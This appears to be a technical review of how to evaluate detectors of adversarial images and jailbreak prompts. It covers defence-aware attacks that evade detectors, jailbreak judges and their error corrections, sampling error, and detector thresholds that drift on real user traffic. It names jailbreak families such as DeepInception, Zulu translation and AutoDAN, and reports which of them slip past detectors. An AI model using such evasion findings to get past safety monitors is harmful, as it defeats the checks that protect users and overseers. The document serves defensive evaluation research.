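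It also matters who designed the attack. Hosseini and colleagues were trying to defeat a detector that another group had proposed. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* tested its own detector, so there was less reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once the results were good. The paper does include some sensible checks. The attack's success rate had nearly levelled off after 200 steps, and it reached 100% when the perturbation bound was above 50/255. But these checks measure how often the attack fooled the classifier, and an attack can pass them and still be poor at avoiding the detector.

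The statistical test shows why evaluating a detector against one defence-aware attack may not be enough. Roth and colleagues had suggested how an attacker might take their test into account, and Hosseini and colleagues tried both that attack and a new one of their own. At one noise setting and a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught 99.9% of standard attacks, 48.8% of attacks of the suggested kind and 2.2% of the new ones. Trying only the suggested attack would have given an undetected rate of about 51%, compared with 97.8% for the new attack.

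Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector by training it on images from their new attack. Training improved the curve for a known attack but did almost nothing for the worst case. At a false positive rate of 5%, the retrained detector caught 62.7% of the images from the new attack, but only 1.7% after they adapted the attack to it. A detector that they trained through repeated rounds of attack and retraining caught 2.9%.

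Tramèr's proof offers a way to spot an implausible curve without designing a new attack. Tramèr counts an image as a failure if the system rejects or mislabels the original, or if it accepts and mislabels any allowed alteration. The original counts as an alteration of size zero, so the worst-case undetected rate already includes originals that the system accepts and mislabels. The only other failures are originals that it rejects. This gives

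share of failures ≤ false positive rate + worst-case undetected rate

The proof shows that the classifier built from the system has an error rate no higher than this share under attack at half the perturbation bound. If 0.1% were the worst case for the statistical test at 8/255, the sum would be 5.1%, and the resulting classifier would label at least 94.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 4/255. The best known classifier in 2021 labeled about 79% correctly, which is a strong reason to doubt that 0.1% is the worst case.

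For the three-rule detector, the sum is 5% + 28.9% = 33.9%, which implies a classifier that is right at least 66.1% of the time. Researchers had already built more accurate ones, so the 28.9% figure passes the check. Passing doesn't confirm the figure, particularly since it covers only targeted attacks, while the proof concerns any wrong label.

Later attacks also defeated other published detectors. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) bypassed the reconstruction detector of Qin and colleagues, and Bryniarski and colleagues evaded four more detectors.

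### Did the detector or the classifier stop the attacks?

The pass rate of successful attacks helps to separate the two. For the defence-aware attacks of Qin and colleagues on MNIST, at a false positive rate of 5%, the figures are:

| Attack and network | Attack success rate | Undetected rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CapsNet | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| Targeted, CNN+CR | 98.6% | 68.1% | 69% |
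| Targeted, CNN+R | 95.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| Untargeted, CapsNet | 88.1% | 37.9% | 43% |
| Untargeted, CNN+CR | 99.4% | 87.7% | 88% |
| Untargeted, CNN+R | 95.1% | 70.5% | 74% |

Under the targeted attack, CapsNet's undetected rate was about half that of the other networks. Most of this difference came from its classifier, which resisted about half of the attempts. Its detector was only slightly better than theirs.

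In the untargeted attacks, by contrast, most of CapsNet's lead came from the detector. The attacker fooled CapsNet nearly as often as the other two networks, but the detector missed only 43% of the successful attacks on CapsNet, compared with 88% and 74% for the other two. The classifier's resistance to producing a particular wrong label may have mattered less here because any wrong label counted as a success.

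These pass rates are only approximate if the two figures in each pair come from different runs of the attack. Qin and colleagues tuned the attack on each network to get the highest undetected rate, but they don't state that the success rate beside it comes from the same setting. The difference between 66% and 69% is too small to mean much either way.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the targeted defence-aware attack fooled CapsNet in 82.0% of attempts and did so undetected in 79.2% of all attempts. The detector missed about 97% of the successful attacks, so it was almost useless in this case.

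For the three-rule detector on CIFAR-10, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* gives a success rate of 46.8% for the defence-aware attack. Dividing the undetected rate of 28.9% by this success rate gives a pass rate of about 62%. Both published figures are for white-box attacks with a bound of 8/255, but again the paper doesn't say that they come from one run. If they do, just over half of the attempts failed to fool the classifier, and the detector caught about 38% of the rest. With the same detector and a classifier that every attack fooled, the undetected rate would have been about 62%, which is still well below the 97.8% for the statistical test but less impressive than 28.9%.

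The black-box results depend even more on the classifier. The system looked safe because attacks built on a substitute model rarely worked on the real one. No black-box attack on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier more than 15.5% of the time, and the highest undetected rate was around 13%. At that rate, the detector could have stopped at most about a sixth of the successful attacks.

### Repeated attempts

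The undetected rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance u of succeeding without being flagged, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − u)^k

With an undetected rate of 5%, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. Reducing the rate to 1% still leaves a 63% chance in 100 attempts. A rate that looks low on a curve may therefore be too high if one success can do serious harm.

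However, independence is a strong assumption. If neither the classifier nor the detector uses randomness, submitting the same image again gives the same result, so 20 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Images also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose an attacker has to use one particular image, such as a photograph of his own face. If the 5% average arises because every attempt works on 5% of images and none works on the rest, his chance of success is 5% however many times he tries. If instead each attempt has a 10% chance on half of the images and no chance on the others, 20 attempts give him a 44% chance. The formula's 64% is too high in both cases. It is more reasonable for an attacker who can use a different image each time, such as a spammer with many pictures to send.

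The formula can also give too low a value, because attackers learn from their failures. A white-box attacker can test thousands of alterations on his own copy of the system, where the defender can't see them, and submit only one that works. The number of submissions then hardly matters, and the worst-case curve already describes the risk.

A defender can respond by blocking an attacker at the first flag. Suppose that 40% of attempts fool the model and the detector misses one in eight of those, so the undetected rate is 5%. If the detector also flags every failed attack, the attacker gets only one attempt and has a 5% chance of success. If it flags no failed attacks, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt fools the model, and then has a one in eight chance of going undetected, or 12.5%. Both figures are far below 64%. The two detectors have the same undetected rate, but the one that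 flags failed attacks is better here.

Blocking works less well if the attacker can easily open a new account, and it can also block honest users. If false positives are independent, an honest user who submits 20 inputs has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once at a false positive rate of 5%, and about a 2% chance at a rate of 0.1%. A defender who plans to block people after a single flag should therefore compare detectors at the far left of the curve.

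## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An undetected rate includes only attacks that succeeded, so a person or a program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The decision is nearly automatic when the attack makes only small changes to a photograph. It is harder when the attack changes what the picture shows, and harder still when the model outputs text rather than a label.

### When comparing labels is enough

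When GoogLeNet labelled the altered panda "gibbon", a program could tell that the attack had succeeded by comparing that label with the original one. Nobody had to look at the image, assuming the perturbation bound had kept the correct label the same.

That assumption can fail in two ways. If an altered 3 looks like an 8 to both people and the classifier, the formula for the undetected rate counts the attack as successful, even though the classifier is right. If the altered 3 looks like an 8 to people but the classifier still labels it 3, the formula counts the attack as failed, even though the classifier is now wrong.

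For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered images to change their correct labels, then showed them to 40 people to check that the labels had changed. An earlier study of handwritten digits, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), found that networks trained to resist ordinary perturbations agreed with people less often on such images. A low undetected rate may therefore leave out some errors in which a classifier ignores a change to the correct label.

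### The human study on SVHN digits

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* tested for the first kind of failure on the house-number photographs of SVHN. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them which digit was closest to the centre of each image. They set no time limit and did not explain the purpose. The images came from five sets:

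- unaltered test images
- black-box attacks that fooled the paper's three-rule system and went undetected
- white-box attacks that did the same
- black-box attacks that fooled an ordinary convolutional network
- white-box attacks that fooled the same ordinary network

All the attacks could change each pixel by at most 16/255. Five people labelled each of the study's 1,500 images, and the published percentages cover only images on which they agreed. Among these, people read 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks as the attacker's target class, compared with 14.3% for black-box attacks on the ordinary network. White-box attacks on the three-rule system resembled the target less often than black-box attacks did.

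The researchers call such attacks "deflected" and argue that the images are hardly adversarial any more, since the network classifies them as people do. An attacker who wanted the system to read an 8 could have photographed a real 8 instead. On this view, the undetected rate includes many harmless attacks.

The argument is convincing if the correct label is whatever people see, but less so if it is a fact outside the picture. Suppose a forger alters the photograph of a cheque so that both the machine and a bank clerk read 8 instead of 3. The machine has read the picture correctly, but the bank still pays the wrong amount.

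The gap between 69.7% and 14.3% also has more than one possible cause. The first group of images had got past a detector, which tends to pass images that resemble its redrawing of the chosen class, while the second had faced none. The first group also included defence-aware attacks. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the resemblance came from the network itself.

### Correcting a curve for deflected attacks

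Multiplying the undetected rate by 30.3%, the share of images that people did not read as the target, assumes that the images on which the raters disagreed were like the others. Under this assumption, an undetected rate of 10% would become about 3%.

Suppose the raters agreed on 60% of the images, a figure invented for illustration. They would then have read 41.8% of all the images as the target class and 18.2% as something else, leaving 40% unresolved. The corrected rate would be between 1.8%, if all the unresolved images were deflected, and 5.8%, if none were.

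The correction also can't apply to the whole curve. The raters saw only attacks that the detector had missed, and the paper doesn't state the false positive rate at which it missed them. A higher threshold would let through attacks that the raters never saw. These would probably look less like the target, because a high score means the image is far from the network's redrawing of that class. The right correction is therefore probably smaller towards the left of the curve, where the threshold is higher.

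The SVHN percentage also cannot be used to correct results from other image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class. It shows one deflected image for each class, but these came from attacks with a bound of 25/255, about three times the bound in its main CIFAR-10 tests. The undetected rate of 28.9% under its defence-aware attack should therefore not be adjusted.

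A sound correction would need human labels for every attack counted as successful, including those the detector flagged. Researchers could then mark the deflected attacks as failures and sweep the threshold again. The denominator would stay the same, because the attacker still made those attempts.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) made a similar correction for a classifier with no detector. Under attack, the classifier mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images, and the team classed 727 as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. Leaving out the invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

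The size of such a correction depends on how the invalid images are counted. The team removed them from both the total and the errors, which reduces the error rate from 26.3% to 20.5%. Keeping them in the total as failed attacks, as the definition of the undetected rate requires, would reduce it to 19.0%. But only 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest showed no clear object, and the argument about deflection doesn't apply to them. Counting only the deceptive images as failed attacks gives an error rate of about 23.5%.

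### Judges for language models

A jailbreak attempt produces a written reply, and there is no correct label to compare it with. Researchers therefore use a judge, usually another program, to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Some judges check only whether the model refused, while others check whether the reply would help someone do harm.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges on eight attacks. It runs each attack on three language models with the same 50 harmful requests, for 150 cases per attack. The first judge uses keywords and counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of replies. The third is Qwen3, a general language model, which checks whether the reply refuses and then rates how specific and convincing it is.

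| Attack | Keyword judge | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 99 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 56 of 150 |
| Low-resource languages | 144 of 150 | 94 of 150 | 4 of 150 |

DeepInception wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story. The undetected-rate curve for this attack would be flat at zero with the fine-tuned classifier as judge, even for a detector that never flagged anything, but would start at 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge. DeepInception produced only one reply per request, so the judges' disagreement can't have come from picking different replies.

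The second attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. On this attack, the classifier counts more replies as successes than the other judge does, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues examined the 50 replies from the model Vicuna that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so it must have accepted at least 21 of those translations.

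There is no such evidence for DeepInception. The study had no independent human labels, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The two judges may also be applying different definitions of success.

Even with a perfect judge, the undetected rate can mislead if the requests aren't actually harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A detector should let harmless requests through, but the undetected rate would count the replies as successful attacks.

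### How well judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals, which are easy to judge, and has 330 replies, 73 of which people labelled as successful jailbreaks. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so the differences between them came mainly from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

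JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed most closely with people. Its false positive rate (the share of failed attacks that it called successful) was 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. The error rates of two other judges on JailMeter-Eva can be calculated from Mu's accuracy and F1 scores.

| Judge | Method | Judge's false positive rate | Recall |
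|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Scores the answer to each part of the request | 3.9% | 92% |
| StrongReject | Checks for refusal, then rates the reply | 5.8% | 89% |
| JailbreakBench | Gives a single overall verdict | 11.7% | 75% |

Recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful. The other three judges, HarmBench, JailbreakRadar and JailMeter, had higher false positive rates than JADES and StrongReject on both sets. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same creators, which might have favoured JADES on that set, but JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which a rival judge's creators built.

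*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges much less reliable, based on 6,642 human labels. The HarmBench judge was right 88.3% of the time on JailbreakQR, but only 45% on one group of replies in this study, where guessing would give 50%. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from one model, depending on the attack.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of replies. The researchers labelled only replies that a first judge had classified as harmful, then balanced the set so that people considered half of them harmless. That removes most of the easy cases. The results are good evidence that judges are unreliable on borderline replies, but they don't show how often a judge is wrong across a typical test. The set also leaves out successful attacks that the first judge missed.

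A judge can also miss successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three judges against 600 human labels. The combination wrongly called 2.3% of failed attacks successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so the overall miss rate would be misleading for either subject.

### The measured success rate

The judge's false positive rate and the detector's are different quantities, although papers often use the same abbreviation for both. The detector's rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags, and it is the horizontal axis of the curve. The judge's rate is the share of failed attacks that it calls successful. It affects only the height of the curve, because the judge is not run on ordinary inputs.

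Let s be the true attack success rate, r the judge's recall and p the judge's false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = r × s + p × (1 − s)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It counts 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly counts 90 of the 900 failures as successes. The measured success rate is 18%, nearly twice the true 10%, and half of the recorded successes are false.

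The error can also go the other way. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is p / (p + 1 − r). The judge overestimates success below that rate and underestimates it above. In the example, the mistakes cancel at 50%. With the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard*, they cancel at about 9%, and a true success rate of 50% would appear as about 39%.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give different attack success rates, even when attacks succeed equally often on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers fool in 50% of attempts, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the judge has 76% recall and a 16% false positive rate on the first system, and 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate on the second. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately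 for each system and attack.

Repeated tries make a false positive more likely, because many tests count a request as a success if the judge accepts any one of the replies. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly record a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 failed tries at each, if its mistakes were independent. This may help to explain a result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest measured success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correcting for false positives.

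### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − p) / (r − p)

In the example, the corrected rate is (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Researchers estimate r and p by having people label a sample of the replies. In one of their examples, with a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 30% and a measured rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide.

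The correction works only if the judge is better than chance, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as a recall (r) above the false positive rate (p). If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small errors become large ones when the two are close. A one-point error in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by 1.25 points when r − p is 80 points, and by 20 points when r − p is five points.

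A measured rate below p gives a negative answer. With p at 10% and r at 90%, a measured 5% becomes −6.25%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge produces false positives less often on these replies than on the ones that people labelled. The judge's error rates can also differ between the two sets without making the answer negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing r and p for another model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' replies.

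A measured rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge with a recall of about 20%, concludes that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check the replies independently. Similarly, DeepInception's 0 of 150 doesn't show whether the attack failed if the fine-tuned classifier can't recognise harmful content inside a story.

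### How the judge's errors change the curve

At a given threshold, let U be the true undetected rate and M the miss rate. The unflagged attacks consist of successful ones, U, and failed ones, M − U. If the judge errs equally often on flagged and unflagged attacks, then

measured undetected rate = r × U + p × (M − U)

With the same judge, a curve that should start at 10% on the left starts at 18%. At the right-hand end, the true and measured rates are both zero. In between, the measured rate includes some failed attacks that it should exclude, because the judge wrongly marks them as successes.

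This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detectors E and F are tested on the same 1,000 attacks, of which 100 succeed, and both have a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary inputs.

| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Failed attacks not flagged | 600 | 100 |
| True undetected rate | 2% | 4% |
| Measured undetected rate | 7.8% | 4.6% |

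Detector E lets through half as many successful attacks as detector F, but F looks better because E also lets through far more failed attacks, and the judge wrongly counts a tenth of those as successful. This error particularly understates the performance of detectors like the one in *BASIS*, which are designed not to flag failed attacks.

If the judge had no false positives and the same recall on every kind of attack, its misses would lower both curves by the same proportion and could not reverse the ranking of the two detectors. But recall can vary between kinds of attack. If a judge never recognises success in attacks that use fiction, a detector can let all of those attacks through without raising its measured undetected rate.

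The correction for a point on the curve is

true undetected rate = (measured undetected rate − p × M) / (r − p)

For E this gives (7.8% − 0.1 × 62%) / 0.8 = 2%, and for F it gives (4.6% − 0.1 × 14%) / 0.8 = 4%. The miss rate M can be computed from the detector's scores alone, without a judge. Subtracting p instead of p × M, as in the simpler correction earlier in the calculation, would give E an impossible −2.75%.

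Even the right formula can fail if the judge and the detector tend to miss the same attacks. If both rely on alarming words, for example, the judge is least likely to recognise success in the attacks that the detector misses. The judge's recall is then lower on unflagged attacks than on attacks in general, so the corrected curve is still too low. Researchers can check for this by having people label a separate sample of unflagged attacks, including some that the judge labelled as failures.

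## Sampling error and thresholds that shift in use

Even with a perfect judge, both rates on an undetected-rate curve are uncertain because each is estimated from a limited number of inputs. Repeating the test with new inputs would move every point a little. The false positive rate also depends on the kind of ordinary input tested. A threshold that flags 1% of one kind may flag 10% of another, and a larger sample of the first kind can't solve this problem.

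### How many ordinary inputs a low rate needs

If a detector flags one of 1,000 ordinary inputs, its estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If the detector flags none of the 1,000, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a detector with that rate would flag nothing in about one in twenty such tests.

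The textbook interval is unsuitable for such small counts. For an observed rate p and n inputs it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With one false positive in 1,000, this gives −0.1% to 0.3%, and with none, the interval has zero width. *Pointwise exact bootstrap distributions of ROC curves* (Dugas and Gadoury, 2009) describes two alternatives. The score interval never extends below zero or has zero width, and gives 0.02% to 0.56% for one false positive. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the 0.003% above, guarantees its coverage but is often wider than necessary.

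The precision of a low false-positive rate estimate depends mainly on how many false positives the test produced. Estimating the rate to within half its value takes about 15 false positives, and to within a fifth takes about 96.

| False positive rate | Inputs needed to show the rate is lower, if none are flagged | Inputs needed to estimate it to within half | Inputs needed to estimate it to within a fifth |
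|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

The sample sizes in the first column are bare minimums. A detector with a true rate of 0.05% would flag at least one of 3,000 inputs about 78% of the time, so it would usually fail to show that its rate is below 0.1%. Few published tests are large enough to support claims like these. The jailbreak comparison by Liang and colleagues used 400 safe inputs, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5% around a 1% false positive rate.

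### Error in the undetected rate

The undetected rate, on the vertical axis, is usually easier to estimate. With 1,000 attacks and an undetected rate of 30%, the textbook formula works well and gives a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. The pass rate of successful attacks can be much less certain. If only 30 of the 1,000 attacks succeed and half of those go unflagged, the pass rate is 50%, with a margin of about ±18 points.

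These figures assume that the attacks are independent. If researchers attack 100 images in ten ways each, and the result depends mostly on the image, the 1,000 attacks give little more information than 100 independent ones. The margin of error on a rate of 30% would then be closer to nine percentage points than three.

Sampling error also depends on whether the threshold or the false positive rate is fixed, a distinction Dugas and Gadoury draw. At a fixed threshold, the errors in the two rates are independent. At a fixed false positive rate, the threshold varies from sample to sample, so sampling error in the ordinary inputs also affects the undetected rate. On a steep part of the curve, this can be the larger source of error. For example, if the undetected rate falls by ten points for each point of false positives, an error of 0.7 points in the false positive rate becomes an error of seven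 points in the undetected rate. A defender can fix only the threshold, since the false positive rate is unknown until the detector is running.

### Bands around a whole curve

A confidence band is meant to contain the entire true curve, say 95% of the time. Drawing a 95% interval at each point and joining the ends generally gives a band that is too narrow, because the true curve can fall outside it at any of many points (Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, 2005, *ROC Confidence Bands*).

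They compared three methods developed by medical researchers. One uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which limits how far an observed distribution is likely to be from the true one. At 95% confidence the limit is 1.36/√n, or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, and the method applies it separately to each axis. The resulting bands were nearly always too wide. With 1,000 inputs, they allow the false positive rate to be off by 4.3 points anywhere on the curve, so they would also be useless for a claim about a false positive rate of 0.1%.

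Macskassy and colleagues recommend fixed-width bands, which come from the bootstrap, a way of estimating sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the data in hand. The same steps work for an undetected-rate curve:

1. Draw a new set of ordinary inputs and a new set of attacks, each the same size as the original. Draw with replacement, so that some inputs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Plot the curve for the new sets and find its greatest distance from the original curve, measured along a fixed diagonal direction.
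3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the distance that 95% of the new curves stay within.
4. Shift the original curve by that distance in both directions to get the edges of the band.

Resampling must keep each attack's detector score paired with its success label and include the failed attacks. Otherwise, the confidence band would leave out the uncertainty in the attack success rate.

In simulations, the fixed-width bands contained the true curve about as often as the 90% target, except with very small samples and in some tests of weak classifiers. But a single width is too wide at the left edge, where the false positive rate is low. With 1,000 ordinary inputs, the standard error of the false positive rate (its typical sampling error) is 1.6 points at a rate of 50% and 0.1 points at a rate of 0.1%, and the band has to be wide enough for both. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*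 (2026) uses a better rule, which divides the deviation at each point by the standard error there before taking the largest, so the band can be narrow where that error is small.

But that method leaves out both ends of the curve, and published checks often do too. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines* (2018) found that its 90% bootstrap bands had about the right coverage, but it checked only false positive rates from 1% to 99%, so the result is not evidence about coverage at 0.1%.

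If the detector flagged no ordinary inputs in the original sample, it will flag none in any bootstrap resample, so the bootstrap interval for the false-positive rate has zero width. Bertail, Clémençon and Vayatis (2008), in *On Bootstrapping the ROC Curve*, found that resampling from a smoothed version of the scores gives more accurate bands, but smoothing can't supply kinds of ordinary input that the sample lacks. At thresholds with only a few false positives, a score or Clopper-Pearson interval is safer than a bootstrap band.

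A repeated test can differ from the first by more than the published interval suggests, because both results contain sampling error. Macskassy and colleagues widen their bands by a factor of √2 to cover a future test of the same size. If the first test gives an undetected rate of 30% ± 2.8 points, the second could therefore differ by up to about four points.

### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

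Suppose detector G has an undetected rate of 30% and detector H has one of 27%, each measured on 1,000 attacks. If the attacks started from different images, the difference is 3 ± 4 points, so H's lead could easily be due to chance.

If both detectors were tested on attacks on the same 1,000 images, the comparison can be much more precise. Dugas and Gadoury call this a paired design, and note that two models' scores usually rise and fall together, since an obvious fraud will score high on both. Suppose 250 attacks get past both detectors, 50 get past only G and 20 get past only H. The 250 cancel out of the difference, so the uncertainty comes from the 70 on which the detectors disagree. The difference is 3 ± 1.6 points, which is good evidence that H is better at this threshold.

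When researchers compare two detectors at a fixed false positive rate, they can estimate the sampling error in the difference between the undetected rates by resampling. In each round, they draw source images with replacement and take both detectors' results for each image. They also redraw the ordinary inputs, reset both thresholds to the chosen false positive rate and record the difference between the undetected rates. The middle 95% of these differences forms a 95% confidence interval. This also works when the researchers tailor an attack to each detector, as long as the attacks start from the same images. If a test includes several attacks on one image, researchers should draw the results of those attacks as a group.

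### Why the threshold needs separate data

Researchers set the threshold to aim for a nominal false positive rate, then observe the realised rate on new inputs. If they set the threshold on the test inputs themselves, the two rates match by construction, and they can't tell from the test whether the threshold would miss its target on new inputs. If they also look at the attacks, they can place the threshold just past a point where the undetected rate drops by chance.

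The nominal and realised false positive rates would differ even if the new inputs came from the same source. When the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of 1,000 validation scores, its true false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Measuring that rate on another 1,000 inputs adds an independent error of about the same size, so a realised rate between about 3% and 7% is consistent with a nominal rate of 5%. With a nominal rate of 1%, the standard error from the validation set alone is 0.3 points, nearly a third of the target.

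Biswas used a controlled version of this procedure to test three prompt-injection detectors. He set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on one set of harmless inputs. He then kept the thresholds fixed while he changed the data, so any change in the results had to come from the data.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of nominal and realised false positive rates in *PASA*. Their detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the noise changes the classifier's outputs and the importance the classifier gives to each pixel. They set thresholds for this detector and four earlier ones at nominal rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then measured the false positive rate on 1,000 unaltered test images, repeating the test ten times. They considered it "highly unlikely" that the nominal rate would hold on the test set.

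Bhusal and colleagues plot the results without giving exact figures. PASA had better false positive rates than the other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while TWS had the lowest rates overall on CIFAR-100. They also warn that MagNet, which seemed to catch many attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, had high false positive rates when it did so. Its published detection rates "at 1%" therefore belong further to the right on the curve. A realised rate below the nominal one doesn't show that a detector has improved either, only that the threshold was stricter than intended.

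A detector that combines two tests, like PASA, can also miss its target false-positive rate because of how it combines them. If each test flags 5% of ordinary images and the detector flags any image that fails either test, it flags between 5% and 10% of them. If an image has to fail both tests, the detector flags at most 5%. The *PASA* paper describes its rule both as failing either test and as failing both.

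### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far the realised rate moves when ordinary traffic changes. They used four open language models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion parameters. Four of the detectors read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt:

- MTK compares the prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the model it sorts them by their distance from the prompt and takes the average position of the nearest harmless ones. It flags prompts for which these averages follow an unusual path through the layers.
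- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect examines hidden states for signals related to refusal.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations of MTK's reference prompts.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and flags passages that are improbable according to a language model.

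The researchers first set thresholds for a nominal 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false positive rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% depending on the model. The rates for GradSafe, the linear probe and perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect's did on three. On WildChat, another set of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

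Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so chance could explain some of the excess. But the researchers estimate that chance would rarely push the realised rate above about 9%, and most combinations still exceeded that after a correction for the number of comparisons. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low for real traffic.

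Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rates back to around 5% but also reduced detection. On Mistral, GradSafe had caught an average of 75.4% of attacks while flagging 30.4% of ToxicChat prompts. With the new threshold, it caught 35.0% of attacks. The detector and its curve on ToxicChat had not changed, so the higher detection rate came from operating at a false positive rate far above the nominal 5%.

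### High AUROC and few attacks caught

The attacks came from twelve families, including added suffixes, translation into Zulu, requests split into parts, persuasive rewording and prompts refined by another language model. The results below are for MTK with thresholds set on ToxicChat at a nominal 5%. Each result lists AUROC first and the true positive rate second.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
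|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and suffix) | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu translation | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

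On Llama-3, MTK ranked SAA attacks above ordinary prompts 92% of the time but caught only one of 500. Other detectors showed the same pattern. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a true positive rate below 20%.

The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so they are a much smaller sample than they seem. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts with different requests in the same template. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these, and 96.9% after they removed the suffix, so MTK's failure was not specific to one request.

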